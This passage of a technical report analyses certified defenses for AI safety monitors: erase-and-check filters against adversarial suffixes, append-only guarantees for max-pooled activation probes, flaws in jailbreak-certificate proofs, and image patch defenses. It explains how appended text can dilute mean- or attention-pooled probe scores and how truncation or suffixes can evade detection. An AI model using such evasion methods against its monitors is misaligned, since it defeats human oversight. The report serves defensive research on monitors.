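For the proof, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let α be a suffix of at most d tokens. At some point the procedure deletes exactly the tokens of α from P + α, which leaves P. The filter flags P, so the procedure labels P + α harmful, whatever α contains.

If the added run can be anywhere, the procedure instead tries deleting each run of up to d consecutive tokens. One of these deletions removes exactly the added run, so the same proof applies. For k added runs, it tries deleting each combination of k runs. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to d for a suffix, nd for one run anywhere and (nd)ᵏ for k runs, where n is the length of the received prompt. For a 16-token request with 20 added tokens and d = 20, a suffix requires 21 checks and a single run anywhere requires 531. Two runs in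 a prompt of the same length could require about 140,000.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They asked Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, whether each text was harmful, and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the same task. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts was 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with DistilBERT, but the DistilBERT result comes from only 120 test prompts, so the true miss rate could still be around 2.5%. Without erasing, DistilBERT missed every harmful prompt once an automated search had added a 20-token suffix.

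For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, the procedure correctly classified more than 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT. When the inserted text could be a single run of tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure with DistilBERT was right on 118 of 120 safe prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Llama 2 lost accuracy faster in that setting because of the extra checks. DistilBERT had the advantage of being trained on shortened safe prompts.

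These prompts were only 8 to 33 tokens long, so deleting up to 30 tokens often removes the whole prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence about false alarms on long documents.

### What exact restoration changes

Erase-and-check uses the any-copy alarm rule from images, but it checks shortened texts instead of masked pictures. Its certificate requires less because the filter has to flag only the original prompt, while an image monitor normally has to flag an unsafe picture under all 36 masks, each of which hides part of the scene.

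The certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's ordinary detection rate. It does not fall as d grows, although a larger d requires more computation and causes more false alarms. A short but decisive phrase causes no special difficulty, because the attacker cannot cover it up.

When a prompt passes erase-and-check, the operator also knows that the filter would not have flagged the original prompt, provided the attacker added at most d tokens in the assumed way.

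This reasoning assumes that the attacker only adds text. If the attacker overwrites tokens, deleting the replacements leaves a gap, and the filter has to detect the harmful request from what remains. As with images, the proof also does not cover harmless prompts that become harmful when the attacker adds text, such as hidden instructions in a web page.

It also does not cover false alarms. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful. But someone who controls a web page that an assistant reads might want to interrupt the assistant's work by triggering a false alarm.

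Checking every possible run takes too much computation for a long prompt. With 10,000 tokens and d = 200, there are almost two million deletions. A defender could instead delete fewer, longer blocks, using the covering idea from images. Fifty blocks of 399 tokens, one starting every 200 tokens, cover every added run of up to 200. But each block may also remove several hundred original tokens, so the filter would have to flag the harmful prompt with any such piece missing. This is the main difficulty with masking images, and checking every run avoids it.

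### Appended text cannot change earlier activations

For text added at the end of the input, a monitor that reads activations may need only one run of the model. The following guarantee is original to this report, but it follows directly from how causal language models work.

In a causal model, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The activation vector hⱼ at token j therefore depends on tokens 1 to j and on nothing after them. Let a prompt P have n tokens, and suppose the monitor gives each token a score g(hⱼ) and takes the maximum:

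s(P) = max(g(h₁), …, g(hₙ)).

If an attacker appends α, the first n activations stay the same, and so do their scores. The new maximum covers the same n scores and some additional ones, so

s(P + α) ≥ s(P).

A monitor that raises the alarm on P therefore also raises it on P + α. If the token scores in P are 0.2, 2.5 and 0.4 and the threshold τ is 1, the score of 2.5 triggers the alarm regardless of what follows. Unlike the guarantee from erase-and-check, this one holds for a suffix of any length and needs no extra checks.

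The argument also applies to scores for fixed-length windows of tokens, because every window inside P keeps its score. More generally, it applies to the maximum of any running score that depends only on the text so far.

This makes erase-and-check possible with a single model run for other kinds of pooling. Running the model on P + α produces the activations for every shortened prompt, since each is the beginning of the full text. The monitor can compute its pooled score after each of the last d + 1 tokens and raise the alarm if any of these scores exceeds τ. For a probe that reads only the last token, this means taking the maximum of the last d + 1 token scores.

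The guarantee does not cover tokens that come after the inserted text, because they can all attend to it. If the insertion comes after token i, only the first i activations are certain to stay the same. When an assistant places a web page before the user's request, the page can therefore change every activation in the request. If the page came after the request, it could not change the scores already computed from the request.

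### Pooling rules that lose the guarantee

With mean pooling, an attacker can lower the average score by appending low-scoring tokens. If 20 tokens have an average score of 1.5 and the threshold τ is 1, appending ten tokens with a score of 0 lowers the mean to 1, which no longer exceeds τ. A last-token probe's score is even easier to change, because it is computed at a token the attacker chose.

With attention pooling, one token may be enough. If the 20 original tokens have equal weights and a single appended token has an exponent 5 higher than theirs, that token receives about 88% of the weight. If its score is 0, the pooled score falls from 1.5 to about 0.18.

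McKenzie and colleagues also tested a "softmax" probe, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight. Each harmless token still lowers the weighted average a little, and the attacker can add many.

The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues describe include several designs that keep the guarantee:

- The exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, as half the new token's score plus half the previous running score. The probe takes the highest value reached. Appended text cannot change the earlier values.
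- MultiMax computes several scores per token with separate "heads", takes each head's maximum over the text and adds these maxima. None of them can fall, so their sum cannot fall either.
- The rolling attention probe takes attention-weighted averages in windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Appended text can change a softmax weight calculated over the whole prompt, but it scales all the old weights by the same factor, which cancels within each window.

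Two more designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The early one multiplies each head's maximum by a learned weight and adds the results. If a weight is negative, appended text can lower the total. For example, with maxima of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and −1, the score is 2. A suffix that raises the second maximum to 4 changes the score to −1. The final design also uses each head's lowest value with its sign reversed. Appended text cannot lower that number either, but the design's output weights can again be negative. A developer could restore the guarantee by forcing these weights to be zero or positive.

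### The Gemini results on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on very long prompts, made by combining requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository. Except where noted, they had trained the probes only on short prompts.

| Probe | Can appended text lower the score? | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
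|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Yes | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Exponential moving average | No | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | No | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | No | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | If an output weight is negative | 4.8% | 1.7% |

False alarms had led the researchers away from ordinary attention. In these results, however, the attention probe trained on short prompts raised no false alarms on long prompts and instead missed most of the attacks.

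The results fit the derivation. Adding hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens to a harmful request can dilute the average score but cannot lower the maximum. This also explains many of the false alarms, since the highest score in a safe prompt can only rise as the prompt gets longer. Rolling attention limits this by requiring high scores across a short window rather than at one token.

A probe can also do well on such a test without any guarantee. Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. But the test added ordinary code, and an attacker could write a suffix that draws most of the probe's attention.

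The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, detected 91.4% of short attacks. At most that share would be certified against appended text. The certified share could be lower because chat systems usually add a few closing tokens after the user's message. Appended text comes before these tokens and can change their activations, so an alarm that depends on them is not certified.

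In the researchers' combined system, the probe classifies clear cases and passes prompts with middling scores to a language model. The guarantee covers prompts whose score is already high enough to trigger an immediate alarm. A suffix cannot lower a middling score either, but it might cause the language model to classify the request as harmless.

Maximum pooling is less suitable when the evidence is spread over a whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes using a maximum were generally worse than probes using an average at recognizing high-stakes conversations. The maximum probes came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough to reveal the answer. Kramár and colleagues found that median AUC differed by only about half a percentage point between ordinary attention and MultiMax on a range of other tasks with the open-weight model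 Gemma 2.

### Responses, truncation and token boundaries

The append-only guarantee does not cover a monitor that reads only the model's response. The suffix comes before the response, so it can change both the response's words and its activations. If a monitor takes the maximum over the prompt and the response, the guarantee still covers the prompt.

The guarantee also fails if the system drops old text to make room for new text. If the limit is 100,000 tokens, an attacker could add enough text to push the harmful request out of the monitor's view. A monitor that reads the text as it arrives can avoid this by storing the highest score so far.

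Models split text into tokens before processing it, and letters added directly after the last word of the original text can change how that word is split. The original activations then stay the same only up to the first changed token. A system that receives the original and added text separately can prevent this by splitting each into tokens independently.

### Numerical differences between runs

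Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. A graphics processor may use a different order when it handles more prompts at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations in two runs. Appended text might have a similar effect by changing the size of the calculation.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how often such differences change a probe's answer. The study covered 768 probes across three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts and three number formats. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

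At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of the answers differed between two runs. Changing only the batch size altered no answers in 201,960 comparisons with float32, the most precise format, but altered 0.14% of answers at the prompt with bfloat16, a less precise format.

The differences were larger for generated text, with 2.8% of answers differing at the twentieth generated token. Most of these changes occurred because rounding had led the model to choose a different word, after which the two runs produced different text. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9% of the probe's answers changed, compared with about 0.15% where they matched. A monitor that reads responses may therefore give different answers depending on how busy the server is, even without an attacker.

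The proof can allow for rounding with a safety margin. If rounding changes each token's score by at most ε, a prompt with a score above τ + ε still triggers the alarm. Khatri's measurements show the usual size of these differences but do not prove a maximum. The experiment also padded every text to 128 tokens, so it did not test whether a longer prompt changes the rounding of earlier activations. Safety monitors may be more sensitive to rounding than these probes because they often work on harder cases, with scores closer to the threshold.

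### Random deletion and majority votes

Some recent certificates for language models use randomized smoothing, taking a majority vote over random variations of the prompt. A vote can protect against both kinds of error, but only if most of the variations give the right answer. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over their shortened prompts could certify against suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers suffixes of up to d tokens.

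Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a random selection of k of the prompt's N tokens and prevent the model from attending to the rest. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to judge such incomplete prompts, then took a vote over 100,000 selections. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a random selection avoids all of them with probability

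ρ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Whenever that happens, the original and attacked prompts look identical to the model. As in voting on image crops, the winning answer is safe if its lead exceeds twice the share of votes that the attacker may control, that is, 2(1 − ρ).

However, the condition in the paper's theorem is a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by exactly 1. When the model sees 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one, ρ is 0.3, so the correct condition requires a lead of more than 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof does not certify even one replaced token at this setting, for which the paper reports an average of 14.6 against its main attack. Even the incorrect condition could certify at most seven replaced tokens, given the number of samples and the 99.9% confidence level.

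Showing the model fewer tokens allows more replacements to be certified. When the model sees 10% of the tokens, the correct condition can certify up to six replacements, while the reported median was 28. But at that setting the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens.

The experiments are still evidence that the defense resists known attacks. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reduced the success rate of an automated suffix attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. The same attack succeeded 12.4% of the time against erase-and-check. This is consistent with the erase-and-check theorem, which does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses without an attack or suffixes longer than d.

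*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) hides random words and fills the gaps with synonyms instead of deleting words. It then keeps the largest group of variations with similar meanings and takes a vote. With 1,000 variations per text and 95% confidence, it reports that ChatGPT-3.5 could withstand an average of 1.58 replaced words in film reviews, 3.51 in news articles and 1.16 in mathematics problems.

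Their theorem requires a lead of 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ, between 0 and 1, represents how stable the answer is when words change. Setting γ = 1 gives the correct condition from the previous method. A smaller γ makes certification easier, but is valid only if it holds for the attacker's worst choice of words. An estimate from ordinary synonyms would not show this.

The proof also requires each replacement to depend only on the words that remain visible. Wang and colleagues choose synonyms using WordNet, a dictionary of related words. If they look up the hidden word, an attacker who changes that word can also change its replacement, and the two variations may no longer be identical. Keeping only the largest group creates a similar problem, because changes in some variations can affect which others count in the vote.

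Neither proof covers inserted text, because both compare two texts of equal length, position by position. Inserting one word at the start moves every later word to a new position, so almost the whole text would count as changed.

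## How much accuracy does certification cost?

On ImageNet, certification no longer reduces ordinary accuracy much. PatchCleanser, a double-masking defense from 2021, classifies 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defense. But when a patch may cover 2% of the image, it guarantees the right answer for only 62.1% of pictures, and it must run the network at least 36 times on each. Unlike these classifiers, which choose among 1,000 labels, a safety monitor makes a yes-or-no decision, usually about a rare danger, so a loss of accuracy that looks small on ImageNet can make it unusable.

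### The families side by side

The table's speeds and its accuracy figures for 2020 to 2023 come from *PatchCURE*, which compared the defenses on a workstation graphics card. The 2024 crop-voting figures, the PatchCURE retest and the MRCert results come from Zhou and colleagues. The patch column gives the share of the image that one square patch may cover. On ImageNet, 2% means 32 by 32 pixels and 0.5% means 16 by 16. Only rows with the same images and patch size are comparable.

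| Defense | Year | Pictures | Patch | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | – | ImageNet | 2% | 83.7 | 0 | 192 pictures per second |
| PatchGuard (small receptive fields) | 2020 | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177 pictures per second |
| Levine and Feizi (crop voting) | 2020 | ImageNet | 2% | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 pictures per second |
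| PatchCleanser (masks on the input) | 2021 | ImageNet | 2% | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 pictures per second |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting (masks on features) | 2023 | ImageNet | 2% | 78.3 | 44.2 | 190 pictures per second |
| CrossCert's crop voting | 2024 | ImageNet | 2% | 71.4 | 41.2 | not given |
| CrossCert's crop voting | 2024 | ImageNet | 0.5% | 71.4 | 50.9 | not given |
| CertMask (one round of masks) | 2025 | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5 | 75.5, recovery not proved | 1,176 runs per picture |
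| PatchCURE, retested | 2026 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4 | 53.4 | not given |
| PatchCURE, retested | 2026 | ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.6 | 63.5 | not given |
| MRCert (certificates at run time) | 2026 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3 | 39.5 | about 2.4 seconds to certify |
| MRCert (certificates at run time) | 2026 | ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.3 | 57.8 | about 2.4 seconds to certify |
| Double masking with mask-aware training | 2026 | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7 | 60.0 | up to 666 runs per picture |

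PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper because the network in that paper was trained on additional images. Later methods have hardly improved on its certified accuracy. PatchCURE's most accurate setting reaches 61.6%, and in 2025 Jacob and colleagues still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images. Later work has mainly improved speed and added run-time certificates. Run-time certificates reduce certified accuracy. For 32-pixel patches, MRCert certifies 14 percentage points fewer images than PatchCURE because its certificates require the same prediction under three or four masks instead of two.

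CertMask's 75.5% does not count as certified recovery, because Lyu and colleagues' counting rule has no proof. The figure is close to what other methods achieve for certified detection. For example, Minority Reports, a 2020 defense that warns when masked copies disagree, reaches 74.3% against the same patch size. CertMask's figure may therefore measure how often the network is right no matter which single mask is applied.

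### Where the accuracy goes

Small receptive fields reduce accuracy even before a defender adds a safer pooling rule. An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 80.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while BagNet-17, its variant with 17-pixel receptive fields, classifies 67.3% correctly because each feature covers too little of the object. Widening the fields to 45 pixels raises accuracy to 74.7%, but a patch then affects more features. With PatchCURE's feature masks, certified accuracy falls from 44.1% for BagNet-17 to 34.9% for BagNet-45.

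PatchGuard's low accuracy was only partly due to its architecture. PatchCURE's version of BagNet-17 classifies 65.4% of clean images correctly, 11 percentage points more than PatchGuard, and its certified accuracy is 18 points higher. PatchCURE uses double masking on the features and a more modern training recipe, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, crop voting lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 10 points, because each vote relies on a narrow part of the picture. A strip of fur may be enough to tell a dog from a church, but not one breed from another. On ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, crop voting still classifies 96.2% of images correctly, less than 3 points below MRCert for 32-pixel patches.

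Masking the input avoids most of this loss because each first-round mask leaves at least 92% of the picture visible. However, the network must run many times. With 36 masks, a clean picture needs 36 runs if all the answers agree and up to 666 if they do not (36 with one mask and 630 with two different masks). Certifying a test picture takes all 666 runs.

The published speeds were measured on clean pictures. An attacker who makes the predictions on many masked copies disagree could slow the defense by a factor of up to 18.5, which matters for a robot that has to act within a fixed time. Running the copies in parallel on several graphics cards shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

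A defender can also save time by using fewer masks, but this lowers certified accuracy. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues measured 83.8% clean and 62.2% certified accuracy at PatchCleanser's most accurate setting, which took 672 milliseconds per picture. The fastest setting, with four masks, took 79 milliseconds and had 82.7% clean and 44.3% certified accuracy. Each of the four masks must be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture, and the certificate requires the right answer even with two of them in place.

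### Choosing where to split the network

*PatchCURE* splits the model in two and reruns only the layers after the split for each mask, so moving the split adjusts the trade-off between accuracy, robustness and speed. The table shows results for a transformer with 12 attention layers and a patch that covers 2% of the image. In the layers before the split, attention stays within columns two tokens wide.

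| Layers before the split | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8 | 46.2 | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1 | 47.8 | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |

The speeds fit a simple model in which the layers before the split run once and the rest run about ten times. With nine layers before the split, the work is 9/12 + 10 × 3/12 = 3.25 times that of an ordinary run. This predicts 59 pictures per second, and the measured speed was 58.4.

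Moving the split from the last layer to the input raises each accuracy measure by about 4 points but makes the defense almost ten times slower. Moving it only from layer 12 back to layer 9 gives over two-thirds of the improvement in certified accuracy, and the defense still handles 58 pictures per second.

The shape of the masks matters more than the split. With all the masking at the input, certified accuracy is 47.8% for the setting named for two-token-wide columns, 53.8% for one-token-wide columns and 61.6% for two-by-two-token squares. None of these settings uses local attention in any layer, so accuracy probably differs because tall masks hide more of the object than square ones. The settings process 19.7, 8.3 and 2.0 pictures per second, respectively, because it takes more of the smaller masks to cover the picture.

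A larger network can also improve accuracy. A 24-layer transformer with all its layers before the split is as fast and accurate as the 12-layer one split at layer 9, but it needs more than twice the memory.

A monitor could use the fastest setting if its probe only averages local features. If the probe requires information from the whole scene, the monitor would have to use one of the slower settings further down the table.

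### Harder patches lower the figures

Headline results are usually for one square patch that covers 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stays above 80% even at 112 pixels, so it does not indicate how much protection remains.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against a rectangle of any proportions with that area. Two square patches of 1% each reduced the figure to 45.8%, while a single patch of 2% reduced it only to 63.2%. An operator who can't rule out a long strip of tape or a second sticker should expect certified accuracy closer to the lower figures.

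On traffic signs, the results depend heavily on how the network was trained. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 99.2% of clean signs correctly. Adding double masking lowers this to 96.1% and certifies only 4.8% of signs. The defense also lowers accuracy against actual patches from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network often misclassifies masked signs.

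With mask-aware training, the defended network classifies 85.7% of signs correctly under attack and has a certified accuracy of 60.0%. Its clean accuracy drops 5.5 points to 93.7%, so it misreads 6.3% of ordinary signs instead of 0.8%, almost eight times as many. The study trained each network only once and tested it on 2,000 signs, so small differences between settings are uncertain.

### From 1,000 labels to one alarm

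Certifying a monitor may be easier than ImageNet accuracy suggests. Many ImageNet errors are confusions between similar classes, such as the mud turtle and the terrapin, and a monitor that only detects turtles would not make them. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image rises from 62.1% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 96.4% with ten distinct classes.

But having few possible answers does not guarantee a good result. *PatchCURE* also tested one setting on three collections of small pictures, again with a patch covering 2% of the image:

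| Pictures | Number of classes | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 96.8 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects) | 100 | 85.2 | 40.2 |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 10 | 95.7 | 33.8 |

The digits have a tenth as many classes as CIFAR-100 and much higher clean accuracy, yet fewer of them can be certified. As with the speed-limit signs, hiding part of a digit can make it look like a different digit. A monitor therefore needs evidence of danger that remains when part of the input is masked, and ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure this.

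Classification accuracy is also a poor guide to a monitor's false-alarm rate. A classifier returns the label with the highest score, and accuracy averages its errors over all classes. A monitor compares one score with a threshold, set so that perhaps one safe input in 1,000 exceeds it. Its false-alarm rate depends on the few safe inputs with the highest scores, and masks can raise those scores without changing the average much.

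Certified detection for image classifiers gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost. The defended classifier in Minority Reports gives the right answer without a warning on 74.3% of clean ImageNet pictures, while a comparable undefended transformer is right on 83.7%. The defense therefore warns unnecessarily on roughly 9% of all pictures. The fast version of PatchCURE that issues warnings scores 64.7% on the same measure. Unnecessary warnings at such rates would overwhelm the people who review a monitor's alarms, though they might be tolerable in a benchmark.

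Computation also matters more for a monitor. A probe's main advantage is that it adds little computation, and masking the input removes that advantage because each masked copy must be run through the network up to the layer the probe reads. If the probe reads layer 31 of 80, 36 copies take about as much computation as 14 full runs of the network. A separate monitoring model could take less.

### One unsafe input in 10,000

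Overall accuracy is the wrong measure when unsafe inputs are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are unsafe, a monitor that never raises the alarm is right 99.99% of the time. Its certified accuracy is also 99.99%, because no patch can change its output.

A more useful one is the number of alarms that a reviewer has to examine for each unsafe input found. If π is the share of inputs that are unsafe, f the false-alarm rate and d the share of unsafe inputs that the monitor flags, this number is

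1 + (1 − π)f/(πd).

If one input in 10,000 is unsafe, a monitor produces about 1 + 10,000·f/d alarms per true detection, where f is its false-alarm rate and d is the fraction of unsafe inputs it catches. Even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that catches 90% of unsafe inputs produces about 12 alarms per true detection.

The table compares this monitor with a certified version that raises the alarm if the monitor flags any of 36 masked copies. All the detection rates are illustrative assumptions. The 3.6% false-alarm rate is the upper limit derived earlier for copies that each have a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

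| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Unsafe inputs flagged, out of 100 | Flagged whatever the patch, out of 100 | Alarms per true detection, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 90 | 0 | 12 |
| Certified, same threshold | up to 3.6% | 95 | 60 | up to 380 |
| Certified, higher threshold | 0.1% | 75 | 40 | 14 |

At the same threshold, certification could increase false alarms from about 1,000 to as many as 36,000. Raising the threshold brings false alarms back to 1,000, but the monitor then misses 25 unsafe inputs instead of 10 when nobody is attacking. If attackers patched every unsafe input in the worst possible way, the monitor would still find 40 of them, with 26 alarms for each one found.

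Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a fraction a of unsafe inputs carries a patch that always makes the ordinary monitor miss them. That monitor finds 90(1 − a) unsafe inputs, while the certified one finds at least 75(1 − a) + 40a. The certified monitor is sure to find more once a exceeds 15/55, or about 27%. Below that, the ordinary monitor may find more, but an operator might still prefer the certified one if the attacked inputs are the most dangerous.

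The balance is different for text added to a prompt, where erase-and-check loses no detections and costs only false alarms and computation.

### Cheaper certificates that allow some errors

To save computation, Xiang and colleagues suggest applying PatchCleanser to only some of the frames in a video. The skipped frames have no guarantee, so this works better for dangers that stay in view for a while than for a single sudden movement.

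*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) instead replaces a compute-heavy certificate with an approximation that takes less compute, and limits how often the approximation is wrong. It starts from randomized smoothing, which takes 2,000 model runs per picture in the paper's main ImageNet experiment, with 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it.

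The approximation, which they call a proxy certificate, adds noise to the input once and approves the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold λ. The defender sets λ in advance on a few hundred unlabeled inputs:

1. Run the full certificate on each input. If it succeeds, no allowed attack can change the answer, so approving that input can't be a mistake.
2. Run the proxy on one noisy copy of each input.
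3. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the inputs that have no full certificate.

"Few enough" has to allow for an attacker who raises the network's confidence. For a permitted error rate α, noise with standard deviation σ and attacks of length up to r, the limit on clean inputs is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit is 2.7%.

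The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs and not for each one. At most 5% of inputs should have an answer that an attack has changed and the proxy still approves. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that received each kind of certificate.

| Attack length r | Full certificate | Proxy certificate | Limit on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
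| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none reported | 0.08% |

The result is probably missing because the experiments used too few inputs. The calibration formula adds one assumed error to those observed, so meeting a limit of 0.08% takes about 1,200 inputs even if the proxy makes no mistakes, and the experiments used 200 to 500.

At r = 0.14, certification takes one run instead of 1,950. Choosing the label still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The operator can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy refuses. This takes 829 runs on average and certifies 72.4% of pictures, slightly more than the full certificate alone because some of the proxy's approvals may be mistaken.

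Zargarbashi and colleagues also classified news articles by topic and allowed an attacker to insert tokens. For one inserted token, the proxy certified 70.7% of articles and the full certificate 89.3%. For five tokens, these shares fell to 4.5% and 14.6%.

They did not test patches, and the standard form of their method does not easily extend to them. If the random noise is replaced with a random vertical strip 19 pixels wide, as in crop voting, a 32-pixel patch overlaps 50 of the 224 possible strips, so it can raise the probability of approval by up to 22 percentage points. To keep mistaken approvals below 5% on patched inputs, the mistaken approval rate on clean inputs would have to be below −17%, which is impossible.

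A version that uses more computation during calibration applies this allowance only to inputs without a full certificate. It could work if fewer than about a fifth of inputs lacked a full certificate. But for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, CrossCert's crop voting leaves at least 30% of images uncertified, based on the difference between its clean and certified accuracy.

A marginal guarantee is also poorly suited to rare dangers. A 5% error allowance permits 500 mistaken approvals among 10,000 inputs. If only one of those inputs is unsafe, an attacker can make the monitor approve it every time without violating the guarantee. Calibrating on unsafe inputs alone would fix this, but only for new unsafe inputs that resemble the calibration examples. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run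 the compute-heavy certificate.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A comparison of certified monitors would need different figures from those in the ImageNet tables:

- **Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.** Each monitor's threshold should come from separate safe inputs, with the defense switched on. Otherwise a monitor can appear more robust simply because it raises more alarms.
- **Two certified rates.** One is the share of unsafe inputs on which no patch can silence the alarm, and the other is the share of safe inputs on which no patch can set it off.
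- **Alarms per true detection.** This requires a realistic share of unsafe inputs, both with and without an attack.
- **The patch and the guarantee.** Results need the size, shape and number of patches, and should distinguish recovery, detection and marginal guarantees.
- **Results by size of the evidence.** An average over large and small dangers can hide the fact that a mask covers all the small ones.
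- **Computation relative to the monitored network.** This should include the slowest case under attack as well as the usual time on clean inputs.

The test set also has to be large enough to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n safe inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 safe inputs, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. A test of 2,000 pictures, as in the traffic-sign study, could not establish either rate even if the monitor raised no false alarms.
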